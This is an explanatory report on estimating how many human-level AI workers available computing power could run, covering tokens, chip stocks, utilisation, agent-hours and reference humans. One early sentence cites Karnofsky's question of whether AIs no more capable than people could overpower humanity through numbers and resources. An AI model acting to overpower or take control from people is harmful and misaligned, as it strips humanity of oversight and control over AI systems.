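# How many human-level AI workers could the world's computing power run?

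## What does it mean to count AI workers by computing power?

An AI worker count is an estimate of how many people's worth of work computers could do if an AI system matched a person at the job. Software is easy to copy, but the hardware needed to run it limits the number of copies that can work at once. Windows on Theory's *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) argued that such a limit exists, noting that the models of the time already needed dozens of GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, just to store their parameters. Many copies can share one stored set of parameters, which reduces the memory needed per copy, but each copy still takes up processor time. Anyone who knows roughly how much computing power exists and how much one worker needs can therefore estimate the number of workers by dividing the first by the second.

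People want the answer for different reasons. Economists are interested in growth. If a shortage of labour holds growth back, a workforce that expands as fast as the supply of chips could speed it up enormously, since the human population can't double in a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power and money going into AI, treats this as the core argument for AI-driven explosive growth. Forecasters are more often interested in the speed of AI research itself. Stewart Hunter and Taylor estimate in *Counting AGIs* that between thousands and tens of thousands of human researchers are behind recent progress, a number that AI workers might overtake quite early. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do virtually anything a human professional can.) Holden Karnofsky (2022), in the Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, asked whether AIs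 no more capable than people could still overpower humanity by having greater numbers and more resources.

All of these uses assume human-level ability, which the division can't show exists. When Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, it added that this did not mean OpenAI could do the jobs of 7 million employees. The figure covers only tasks that the models can already perform, and there is still a gap between those tasks and a whole job. In a November 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, Kelly Hong tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

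### Models, tokens and chips

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, the developer runs the model over huge amounts of text and adjusts the parameters until its predictions are good. Inference means running the finished model to produce output. A worker count is about inference, but training also matters because it uses the same chips, leaving fewer for inference.

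Language models read and write tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. The model processes each token once, in a run called a forward pass. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains that each parameter in use contributes one multiplication and one addition per token. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, so a forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter in use. Relating each token to the text before it takes extra computation, which grows with the length of that text, so this estimate is too low for long documents.

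Only the parameters that a model uses for a given token, called active parameters, count toward the computation for that token, and in many models these are just a fraction of the total. Outside estimates give GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, about 1.76 trillion parameters, of which perhaps a tenth are active at a time. *Counting AGIs* therefore gives two possible figures for the computation per token, 3.5 trillion FLOP if all the parameters are active and 350 billion if a tenth are. An analyst who picks the wrong one is off by a factor of ten before making any assumption about workers. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to generate 60 trillion tokens at the lower figure.

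A chip's speed is the number of operations it can perform per second, or FLOP/s. Data centres contain many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that dominated AI work in 2023 and 2024. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s when it stores each number in 16 bits. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the near future of AI, rates the chip at about 15,800, which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. Dividing by 16 gives roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second.

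The same chip runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, uses 8-bit speeds to define the H100-equivalent. This choice rarely changes how one chip compares with another, but it doubles the FLOP/s in a given number of H100-equivalents. Two estimates of the number of AI workers may therefore differ only because they use speeds for different bit widths.

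Chips also fall well short of their rated speed. Utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved in real work, can be low for inference. Epoch AI assumed 5% to 30% in its OpenAI estimate. One cause is that processors often wait for data from memory, so memory bandwidth and batch size (how many requests a system handles together) matter as well as FLOP/s. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

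### The formula

Nearly every estimate is a version of the same division:

**number of workers = (computing power available × share used for inference × utilisation) ÷ computing power one human-equivalent worker needs**

A human-equivalent worker here is the amount of AI activity that does as much work as one person in the same period.

Suppose a company has 1 million H100-equivalents and uses all of them for inference. Their combined peak is 10^21 FLOP/s. At 10% utilisation, they do 10^20 FLOP/s of useful work. The company's model has 100 billion active parameters, so each token takes 200 billion FLOP. If one worker needs 10 tokens per second, it needs 2 trillion FLOP/s. Dividing 10^20 by 2 × 10^12 gives 50 million workers.

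If the model were ten times larger, with 1 trillion active parameters, each token would take ten times as much computation and the company could run 5 million workers. A tenfold change in any other input would also change the result tenfold. The count therefore depends on whether the 10 tokens per second include what the worker reads, because reading takes forward passes just as writing does. If the worker writes 10 tokens per second and reads eight for every one it writes, the ratio that Epoch AI used to represent general usage, the model has to process 90 tokens per second and the original 50 million workers fall to about 5.6 million.

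These round numbers are close to a real company's. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and used around 44% of them for inference. By its estimate, they supplied roughly 10^25 FLOP a day, or a little over 10^20 FLOP/s, which is almost the same useful computing power as in the example. The total is similar despite the smaller share because Epoch assumed 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, which runs faster. Epoch also estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, had between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters.

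The top half of the formula carries some uncertainty. Epoch's 90% interval for OpenAI's total stock ran from 800,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents, less than a factor of two, and its range for utilisation spans a factor of six. The bottom half can matter far more, and it is where the methods mainly differ. The figure of 10 tokens per second comes from Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who meant it as a generous allowance for one person's writing, speaking and thinking. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, took 100 tokens a minute as the pace of a person's internal monologue. Another approach counts the tokens used to complete a task. For software tasks that take a person an hour, drawn from a study by the testing organisation METR, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. A further method assumes instead that a worker needs as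 much computing power as a human brain, for which 10^15 FLOP/s is a common guess.

Here is what each assumption does to the company in the example, with its chips, utilisation and 100-billion-parameter model held fixed:

| What one worker needs | FLOP/s per worker | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens per minute | 3.3 × 10^11 | 300 million |
| 10 tokens per second | 2 × 10^12 | 50 million |
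| 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour of human work | 5.6 × 10^12 to 5.6 × 10^13 | 18 million to 1.8 million |
| The computing power of a brain | 10^15 | 100,000 |

The highest answer is 3,000 times the lowest, even though the chips are the same in every row. The rows also use different definitions of equivalence to a human worker. An AI that matches a person's pace of speech may not match their output. The task figure is at least based on completed work, though only in software.

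### Copies, worker-years and deployed workers

"How many AI workers?" can refer to three quantities, and discussions of the subject often slide between them.

One measure is the number of copies running at once. Each running copy, or instance, keeps its own context. Li and Bye (2026) count this way in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, defining an agent as one continuously running session. An instance need not equal one worker. The company in the example can produce 500 million tokens per second. If each instance generates 50 tokens per second, the company can run 10 million instances, which do the work of 50 million people by the standard of 10 tokens per second. The same machines could therefore be reported as running "10 million agents" or "50 million workers".

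Worker-years, by contrast, measure how much work a fixed amount of computation can do. Dividing the available FLOP/s by the FLOP/s each worker needs gives a number of workers, whereas dividing a total number of FLOP by the same requirement gives a length of time. For example, 10^27 FLOP of useful computation could run workers that each need 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s for a combined 5 × 10^14 seconds, or about 16 million years. That is enough for 16 million workers for a year or 190 million for a month, provided enough chips exist to run that many together. Karnofsky's well-known figure of several hundred million copies "for about a year each" is also an amount of work. Readers who leave out the last few words mistake it for the number of workers that could run continuously.

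The count also depends on working hours. Software can run 168 hours a week, compared with 40 for a full-time employee, so an AI agent running nonstop works as many hours as a little over four full-time employees. Li and Bye make this conversion when they equate the working hours of 1.9 billion agents running a cheaper model with those of 8 billion full-time workers. They note that the speed and quality of the work are separate matters.

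The remaining quantity, the number of workers that companies would in fact deploy, depends partly on who gets the chips. In *Counting AGIs*, Stewart Hunter and Taylor assumed that the first company to build an AGI would run it mainly on its own hardware. One reader objected that such a company could turn rented computing power directly into revenue, and so could outbid every other customer until most of the world's chips were running AGIs. Stewart Hunter and Taylor replied that long-term contracts would tie up some of those chips and that it wasn't obvious how fast the company could expand. The objection seems right that the share of chips running AGIs would grow, but the reply concerns how quickly, which matters a great deal for estimates of the first few months.

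The number of AI workers deployed also depends on demand. Li and Bye estimated that chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run enough top-tier agents to supply the weekly hours of about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. If only 20% of that computing power served paying customers at current prices, an assumption they call conservative, revenue would be $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers would reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if their revenue kept growing fivefold annually. Unless demand grows faster than that, many of the potential agents will go unused, though a glut would presumably lower prices and create demand for work that isn't worth paying for today.

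A few months earlier, in May 2026, Epoch AI had been more worried about a shortage of chips. It estimated that the world's most recent Nvidia chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second with a large open model, depending on how much text each request involved. It estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. Because the ranges overlap, they don't show whether chips were scarce at the time. But Epoch's proxies for demand were growing about tenfold a year while supply was growing 3.4-fold, and if that continued, demand would exceed supply.

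## What counts as one AI worker, and which human is it compared with?

Unlike chips and tokens, AI workers have no standard unit, so a count of them depends on how much running software is treated as one worker and which person that worker is compared with. Either choice can change the total more than any uncertainty about the number of chips.

### Calls, sessions and systems

The smallest unit we could count as an AI worker is an API call, in which a program sends a model a single request and the model writes an answer. A popular service handles thousands of these calls a second. Counting each one as a worker would be a mistake, because one worker can handle many calls, just as one bank employee answers many phone calls.

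An agent session lasts longer. The model plans a step, calls a tool such as a search engine, waits for the result, adds it to what it has already read and plans again. One session can involve hundreds of API calls that all build on the same context, so people usually mean a session when they talk about an instance, or running copy, of a model.

"Running" doesn't quite fit here, because the model computes nothing while it waits for a tool. TrendForce (2026), a memory-chip market research firm, notes that planning steps and calling tools takes CPUs (general-purpose processors) as well as GPUs. It also describes an Nvidia system that moves the KV cache, the stored record of an instance's context, out of GPU memory into larger, slower storage. An operator can do this for sessions that are waiting for a tool, and so keep more sessions open than its GPUs can serve at once. If sessions spend half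 their time waiting, GPUs that can generate text for 1,000 sessions at once can keep about 2,000 going, and a report's count of "concurrent agents" could be either number.

People are also leaving sessions to run for longer. According to Buntz (2026), Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, now writes "loops" instead of prompts. Loops are small systems that keep an agent working until it meets a set condition. An agent in a loop can run overnight unattended.

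A persistent worker has a memory that carries over from one session to the next, such as notes on its clients and past mistakes. Of all the candidates, it looks most like an employee. But its memory is a file that ten sessions can open at once, so it is unclear whether they are ten workers or one worker in ten places. Office colleagues share what they learn only slowly and in part, whereas Epoch AI pointed out in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* that workers of this kind could share whatever each of them learned on the job.

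Some AI systems start agents of their own, so the number of workers depends on what is counted. Suppose an insurer installs one such system to process claims. A coordinating agent keeps 50 sub-agents busy day and night. Each sub-agent processes one claim in a little over 14 minutes and then closes, and the coordinator starts another, for a total of 5,000 sub-agents a day. The insurer could accurately report one AI worker (the system it bought), 50 (the instances its data centre runs at a time, or 51 with the coordinator) or 5,000 (the sub-agents started in a day). If a human claims handler gets through ten claims a day, the system also does the work of 500 people, and this is the only one of the four figures that depends on what the software achieved.

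Anthropic's experiments show how easily an operator can change the number of workers. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic had Claude design proteins that bind to chosen targets. In one arrangement, a single session worked on every target. In the other, each target had its own session, and the sessions ran in parallel. If each session counts as a worker, the first arrangement has one worker and the second has as many workers as targets, for the same assignment. The single session also had 48 hours and up to 12,500 H100-hours to run specialised design software. That is an average of up to about 260 H100 chips for one worker, in addition to the chips needed to run Claude.

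### Agent-hours

Counting agent-hours (the number of agents multiplied by the hours each one runs) removes some of this confusion. The insurer's system uses 1,200 agent-hours a day, excluding the coordinator, whether its owner describes it as 50 long-lived agents or 5,000 short-lived ones.

In September 2026 two companies reported enough detail to do this calculation for real projects. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down by producing infinite speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a single system of agents, split into groups whose members could message each other. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and found it 88 hours after the first agents started. A group of nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem, about fluids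 without viscosity, in about 50 hours.

The other project was Anthropic's search of DNA data, which found an enzyme system accompanied by a repeating pattern similar to CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. The search used 950 agents over 21 hours, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

Taking a full-time job as 2,000 hours a year, or 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, the three efforts come to:

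| Project | Agents | Hours | Agent-hours | Same number of hours in full-time years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes proof | about 10,000 | 88 | up to 880,000 | up to 440 |
| Fluids without viscosity (Euler equations) | nearly 100 | about 50 | about 5,000 | 2.5 |
| DNA search | about 950 | 21 | about 20,000 | 10 |

The first row is an upper figure for the group that found the proof, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems partway through, after it saw the Euler result. If the Euler group started at the first launch and the Navier–Stokes group reached full size only when the Euler group had finished, the 10,000 agents worked together for about 38 hours, or 380,000 agent-hours. We can't tell which figure is closer from the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote on the problem, because that total works out at roughly 41 tokens per second per agent for the first row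 and 95 for the 38-hour case, and a model can write at either speed.

The last column does not measure an equivalent amount of human work. Mathematicians had been stuck on Navier–Stokes for about 90 years, and it seems unlikely that 440 typical ones would have solved it by working full time for another year. By that standard, an agent-hour achieved far more than a human hour. But many of the agent-hours probably contributed very little. OpenAI set its groups to explore different approaches, with some trying to prove that flows always stay smooth and others that they can break down. It then passed the most useful ideas between groups. The agents also sent 2.7 million messages on the way to the proof, about 270 for each of the 10,000 agents, and reading messages takes time, as it does in any large organisation.

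Even within the project, agent-hours weren't equivalent, because OpenAI was still training the model and switched its agents to a newer version when one became available. The hours at the end came from a model that was better at mathematics than the one at the start.

The DNA search raises a different difficulty, which is deciding what job the agents did. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with making the discovery under "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. Constantin reported in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) that an agent spotted the repeats by eye. The other agents' hours were still useful, since a search has to cover the places where there is nothing to find. Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". One wrote, in a post that *Media Monitor* describes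 as viral, that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. Nobody had yet done that. On this view, the 20,000 agent-hours replaced only the early stage of a biologist's project, and comparing them with the time a whole discovery takes would overstate what the agents did.

### How many hours does a person work?

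A copy that never stops runs for 8,760 hours a year, while a full-time job takes about 2,000, so the copy is equivalent to 4.4 full-time employees. Comparing single weeks gives a slightly lower figure, 4.2, because it leaves out employees' holidays. This multiplier explains much of the gap between counts of agents and counts of workers. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a page of research summaries, estimates that 33 million to 171 million agents using the most capable models could run at once on memory chips shipped through 2027. Li and Bye's estimate of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, derived from the same work, is that range multiplied by 4.2.

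Other estimates assume different working hours, often implicitly. Epoch AI estimated 7 million digital workers by comparing the tokens that OpenAI's models produce in a day with an eight-hour human day. One half of the calculation used the number of tokens that tasks require. The other assumed that people think at 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Because the models produce tokens every day, the comparison implies a human who works eight hours every day, or 2,920 hours a year, which makes the multiplier 3 instead of 4.4. If the human works 2,000 hours a year, the estimate rises to about 10 million. If the human thinks 24 hours a day, it falls to 2.3 million.

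Estimates that divide a system's tokens per second by a person's tokens per second assume that each worker thinks around the clock. The earlier example used this method to get 50 million workers at 10 tokens per second, which is equivalent to nearly 220 million full-time employees.

Mixing the two conventions distorts comparisons between methods. Epoch AI compared its 7 million workers with a figure of about 100,000, which it got by dividing OpenAI's daily 10^25 FLOP by the 10^15 FLOP/s of a human brain. But the 100,000 figure assumes each brain runs 24 hours a day. On an eight-hour day, it would be closer to 350,000. Epoch described the gap between the methods as around 500-fold, but 7 million is only 20 times 350,000.

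*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, instead counts an AI worker as software that works a 40-hour week. Each worker produces 100 tokens per second while working, or 57.6 million a month. The post estimates that the world had 6.8 million such workers in early 2026. About 1.6 million copies running nonstop would work the same total hours.

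Speed multiplies the count again. Suppose a company runs 50,000 copies that each work at 15 times human speed. The steps are:

- 50,000 × 15 = 750,000 people working around the clock
- 750,000 × 4.38 = about 3.3 million people in full-time jobs

On Epoch's eight-hour day, the result would be 2.25 million. AI 2027 forecasts that one company will be able to run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, which is about 220 million full-time workers by the same arithmetic.

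These sums assume that a copy that thinks 15 times as fast as a person also finishes its work 15 times as fast. Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours, ten of them spent waiting for things that faster thinking can't speed up, such as a laboratory test. The copy still waits ten hours, then does the other 90 hours' work in six. It finishes in 16 hours, about six times as fast as the person, so the 50,000 copies do the work of around 1.4 million full-time workers instead of 3.3 million. The company could recover most of the loss by running other sessions on its GPUs during the waits, but it would then have far more than 50,000 sessions open.

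### Which human?

So far this report hasn't specified which person "a person" refers to. An obvious choice is the median worker, since an economist might want to count AI workers as additions to the labour force. An estimate that uses the median worker has to leave out much of the job or assume that robots will do it, because the median worker in most countries doesn't spend the day at a computer. Much of the work involves lifting, driving, cooking or looking after people, which software in a data centre can't do however fast it runs.

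Comparing AI with an expert also changes the number, because the same output equals the work of fewer people when each person does more. Suppose an AI system checks a million contracts a day, and each would take an average clerk three hours and an experienced lawyer one. On an eight-hour day, the system replaces 375,000 clerks or 125,000 lawyers. But if only the lawyer can do the job properly, a system that merely matches the clerk replaces no lawyers, however many contracts it checks.

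Many estimates depend on an unstated choice of reference human. Half of Epoch AI's calculation is based on completed tasks and uses the time human coders need, so its reference human is a programmer. The other half is based on thinking speed, so its reference human could be anyone. When Epoch AI judged models against its own standard for an employee, the reference human was someone Epoch would hire.

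Remote workers are probably the fairest comparison for current systems, because all their work already passes through a computer. Epoch AI estimated 7 million digital workers and suggested that, even with no more than that, AI able to do the jobs of software engineers and remote workers could affect tens of millions of people. Li and Bye used a similar group, writing that agents running on the chips of the next two years could easily work more hours than all US knowledge workers do today.

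After choosing the kind of human, an author still has to decide how large a group to hold the total up against. Here are the 50,000 fast copies from the example above, counted first as copies and then as full-time workers:

| Compared with | As 50,000 copies | As 3.3 million full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of the leading AI companies (about 10,000) | 5 times as many | 330 times as many |
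| The world's largest employer (2.1 million) | 2.4% | 1.6 times as many |
| Full-time workers in the US (about 135 million) | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| The world's working population (roughly 3.5 billion) | 0.001% | 0.09% |

3.3 million AI workers would be very few compared with the world's workforce. But if all of them did AI research, and did it as well as the people who do it now, they would outnumber those people hundreds of times over. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies employ roughly 10,000 people in total, and the number of researchers is smaller still. Epoch, whose own estimate is 7 million AI workers, judged that this many couldn't produce explosive economic growth even if they could replace people completely, but might speed up AI progress considerably if they were concentrated on AI research.

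This is why people can cite the same estimate to support both alarming and dismissive claims. Someone worried about AI that improves itself will naturally use the top row of the table, while someone asking about next year's GDP will use the bottom row. Neither choice is wrong, but the top row requires a much more capable AI, since matching an AI researcher is harder than matching the average worker worldwide at the desk-based part of their job.

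### Individuals or units of work

Individual instances are worth counting. A company that wants to answer 10,000 phone calls at once needs 10,000 sessions, even if each session runs ten times faster, because the callers still talk at the same speed. The number of instances also affects how much memory is needed, since each has its own context, and how much supervision is needed, since each can take its own actions. OpenAI kept its Navier–Stokes agents isolated and monitored throughout, and the work this took depended partly on the number of agents.

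The number of instances can't measure a workforce. If the insurer replaced its 50 sub-agents with 100 that each ran at half the speed, it would process the same number of claims. Also, 10,000 copies of one model lack the variety of 10,000 people. If the model has a blind spot, every copy is likely to have it, and adding more copies won't help much.

Economists studying wages or growth are better off counting units of work. The insurer's system does the work of 500 claims handlers however its designers divide it up. This measure also covers AI that takes over only part of a job. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said that AI now does work they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. Those cases have no identifiable AI worker to count, but someone could in principle add up the work that AI took over.

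The drawback of counting by units of work is that the conversion rate between AI and human output differs from task to task. Epoch AI noted that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, but may need many more for programming tasks. The same system could therefore equal a large number of translators or a much smaller number of programmers. In the 01.me estimate, the two ways of counting differ by a factor of 10 to 100. It gives 6.8 million AI workers, counted as individuals on a 40-hour week, but their output of code and documents is estimated to equal that of 68 million to 680 million people. The count of individuals looks more precise than that tenfold range mostly because it omits the conversion between AI and human output.

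Adding up units of work can also be misleading, because some work is hard to divide among many workers. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that even millions of virtual researchers might be limited by how well they could divide a research problem, coordinate the work and combine the results. Twice as many workers can process twice as many insurance claims, because each claim can be handled separately. But a step in research often depends on the result of another, so 50,000 copies that each do the work of 66 people are likely to get further than 3.3 million copies that each work at the pace of one employee, even though both groups contain the same number of units of work.

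## How much computing power is available to run AI?

By late 2026 the world was probably running AI chips equivalent to about 40 million H100s, of which OpenAI alone had perhaps 5 million to 7 million. Nobody publishes either number. Both are extrapolated from Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, which are based on sales figures, electricity use and some guesswork.

### The world's stock of chips

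Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch adds up separate estimates for each chip designer, based mostly on revenue and typical prices. It is most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed some of its shipments, and least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips. Most of Epoch's 90% intervals span about a factor of two.

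New chips can't run AI until they are installed, which can take weeks or months. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later cut this to weeks. Technical problems can make the wait longer, as in early 2025, when overheating racks reportedly held up many of Nvidia's new GB200 chips for months. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the typical delay was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two. Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* puts the world total at 20.2 million on 31 March 2026, which fits the shorter delay.

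We have to extrapolate for the rest of 2026. The estimates above imply sales of about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, chipmakers would sell roughly 30 million more during 2026, and the stock would reach about 50 million by the end of the year, with about 40 million running. This projection seems plausible because Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in its third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is half of what the entire industry sold in the last quarter of 2025.

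About 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Epoch can trace it through customs records because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. China's share of the number of chips is higher, about 18% (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*), but many of them are weaker models. Ten percent of the March 2026 total is about 2 million H100-equivalents, so China had only slightly more computing power than OpenAI had three months earlier. Smuggling could make China's true total somewhat higher.

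### What the leading developers have

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers use, whether or not they own it. The 2024 figures for every developer except OpenAI come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100-equivalents) | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
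| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI had only 103,000 at the end of 2023. The earlier estimate of 1.1 million for OpenAI in 2025 falls between its two year-end figures, as expected for a fleet that more than quadrupled during the year.

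Epoch's estimate for OpenAI is the easiest to follow, because the company has disclosed how much power its data centres could draw: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. Suppose Nvidia sold a million H100s in a year, each needing 1,500 watts with its supporting equipment, and a million older A100s needing 1,000 watts each. If OpenAI added 100 megawatts that year, Epoch would assign 60 megawatts to H100s and 40 to A100s, enough for 40,000 of each.

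Epoch then checked the result against OpenAI's spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, enough to rent 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the prices of the time. This is close to the 1.74 million estimated from electricity. The estimates for 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and about 384,000 from power.

The figure for Anthropic comes from OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI is a competitor and so not the best source, but other evidence suggests that the figure is roughly right. Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, alone had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rents many other chips from Amazon and Google. However, Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips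 or growth late in the year could explain why that is lower than three-quarters.

The computing power of Google's and Meta's AI labs is harder to estimate because the labs share chips with the rest of each company. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, probably more than any other company, but devoted around half of its AI computing power to its cloud business. Epoch thinks DeepMind's share of the total could be between a third and two-thirds. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because its parent company, SpaceX, has disclosed the number of chips in its main data centres.

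Epoch has not published equivalent figures for the end of 2026, but spending allows a rough estimate. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Newer chips do more per dollar, so its total computing power should more than triple, and outside forecasts of its electrical capacity suggest growth closer to fourfold. The range of 5 million to 7 million is based on these growth estimates.

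Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If all of it went to renting chips, it would pay for about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at $2 an hour each, or 3 million at $1.50. Both prices are roughly in line with long-term contract prices in 2025 and their rise of about 30% since.

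### What uses the rest

Together, the five developers in the table had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% of the 16 million then running. Epoch AI concluded that their share was probably under half, even allowing for uncertainty. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for only 15% to 20%.

Epoch did not attempt a full breakdown of the remainder. Much of it runs recommender systems, which choose which posts and advertisements people see. Outside analysts think these systems take around half of the AI chips at Meta, where they support an advertising business that brings in over $200 billion a year. Other chips run smaller developers' language models, open-weight models (which anyone can download) and systems for making video, controlling robots or studying biology.

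Some of the rest already runs the leading developers' models. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own chips, and Epoch thinks this could take up to a quarter as much computing power as OpenAI's whole fleet. Those chips add to the number of workers that OpenAI's technology could support, but not to the number that OpenAI itself could direct.

### How much of it does useful inference?

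Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power for inference in 2025, which agrees with its later finding that the company split its chips roughly evenly between inference and research. Anthropic spent more than half of its computing budget on research and training that year.

These shares reflect business decisions, and a company with human-level AI might make different ones. It could stop training new models for a month and nearly double the number of workers it ran. But if those workers did AI research, they would need chips for their experiments, just as human researchers do, so the company couldn't move every chip to inference.

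Utilisation has a wider range than the inference share. Epoch AI's range for OpenAI is 5% to 30%. When Epoch fitted a model of inference to 111 benchmark runs, it found that processors reached about 65% of their peak speed while computing. Overall utilisation is lower because processors spend much of their time waiting for data.

In Epoch's idealised model of a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, the processors can spend most of their time waiting for data. Suppose the rack handles 100 requests at once, each with 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write. The batch needs about 150 milliseconds of computation but about 920 milliseconds to move data between memory and processors, so the processors are busy only 16% of the time. With around 870 requests at once, they would be busy all the time. Real systems often don't reach full use because demand varies over the day and customers won't wait for a batch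 to fill up.

AI workers might raise utilisation towards the top of Epoch's range, since a company could save non-urgent work for quiet hours. Long documents would lower it, because the chips have to read more stored context for each new token. A utilisation of 10% is a reasonable middle value, but using 5% or 30% instead would halve or triple the estimated number of AI workers.

### Which chips belong in the count?

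Stewart Hunter and Taylor assume that the first human-level AI would have no more computing power than the cluster that trained it. They argue that competition for chips would be too fierce for a company with such a system to get many that it hadn't built itself. If a government developed the system first, it would probably keep it inside secure facilities.

Recent deals have weakened the argument that competition would stop companies from renting chips to their rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and their suppliers include direct rivals. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month, even though SpaceX develops competing models. Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Google, which both competes with Anthropic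 and rents chips to it, has also signed a deal to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX. Rivals have not refused so far, but they might become less willing to rent out their chips if a customer's AI threatened their whole business.

A developer also has many more chips than it needs to train one model. Epoch estimates that 1 million H100-equivalents could handle dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, and that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs. The finished model could replace older models on the chips that already serve customers.

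Security is a better reason to exclude chips, because a government or company worried about theft might refuse to run its AI on other people's servers. The reader who objected to Stewart Hunter and Taylor's assumption accepted this, but expected the refusal to last only a few months. Even during those months, the AI need not be limited to the training cluster. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A US government that wanted more secure capacity would therefore need to negotiate with only a few companies, though securing their data centres would take time.

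The reader's main objection is that a company with human-level AI could outbid every other customer. This seems right for any single chip. The most demanding assumption in the earlier comparison is that a worker needs as much computing power as a brain. Even then, a worker takes ten H100s at 10% utilisation, which would cost about $20 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. An American company pays a software engineer much more than that. If the worker needs only 10 tokens per second from a model with 100 billion active parameters, the cost is 4 cents an hour. Hardly any other use of a chip could compete, provided the AI could do the engineer's job.

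Outbidding everyone for all the chips would be much harder. Renting 40 million H100-equivalents at $2 an hour would cost $700 billion a year, about 15 times Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026, and prices would rise as the company rented more. Many chips would also be unavailable at first, because cloud contracts commonly last about five years, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Meta would want a very high price for the chips that run its advertising.

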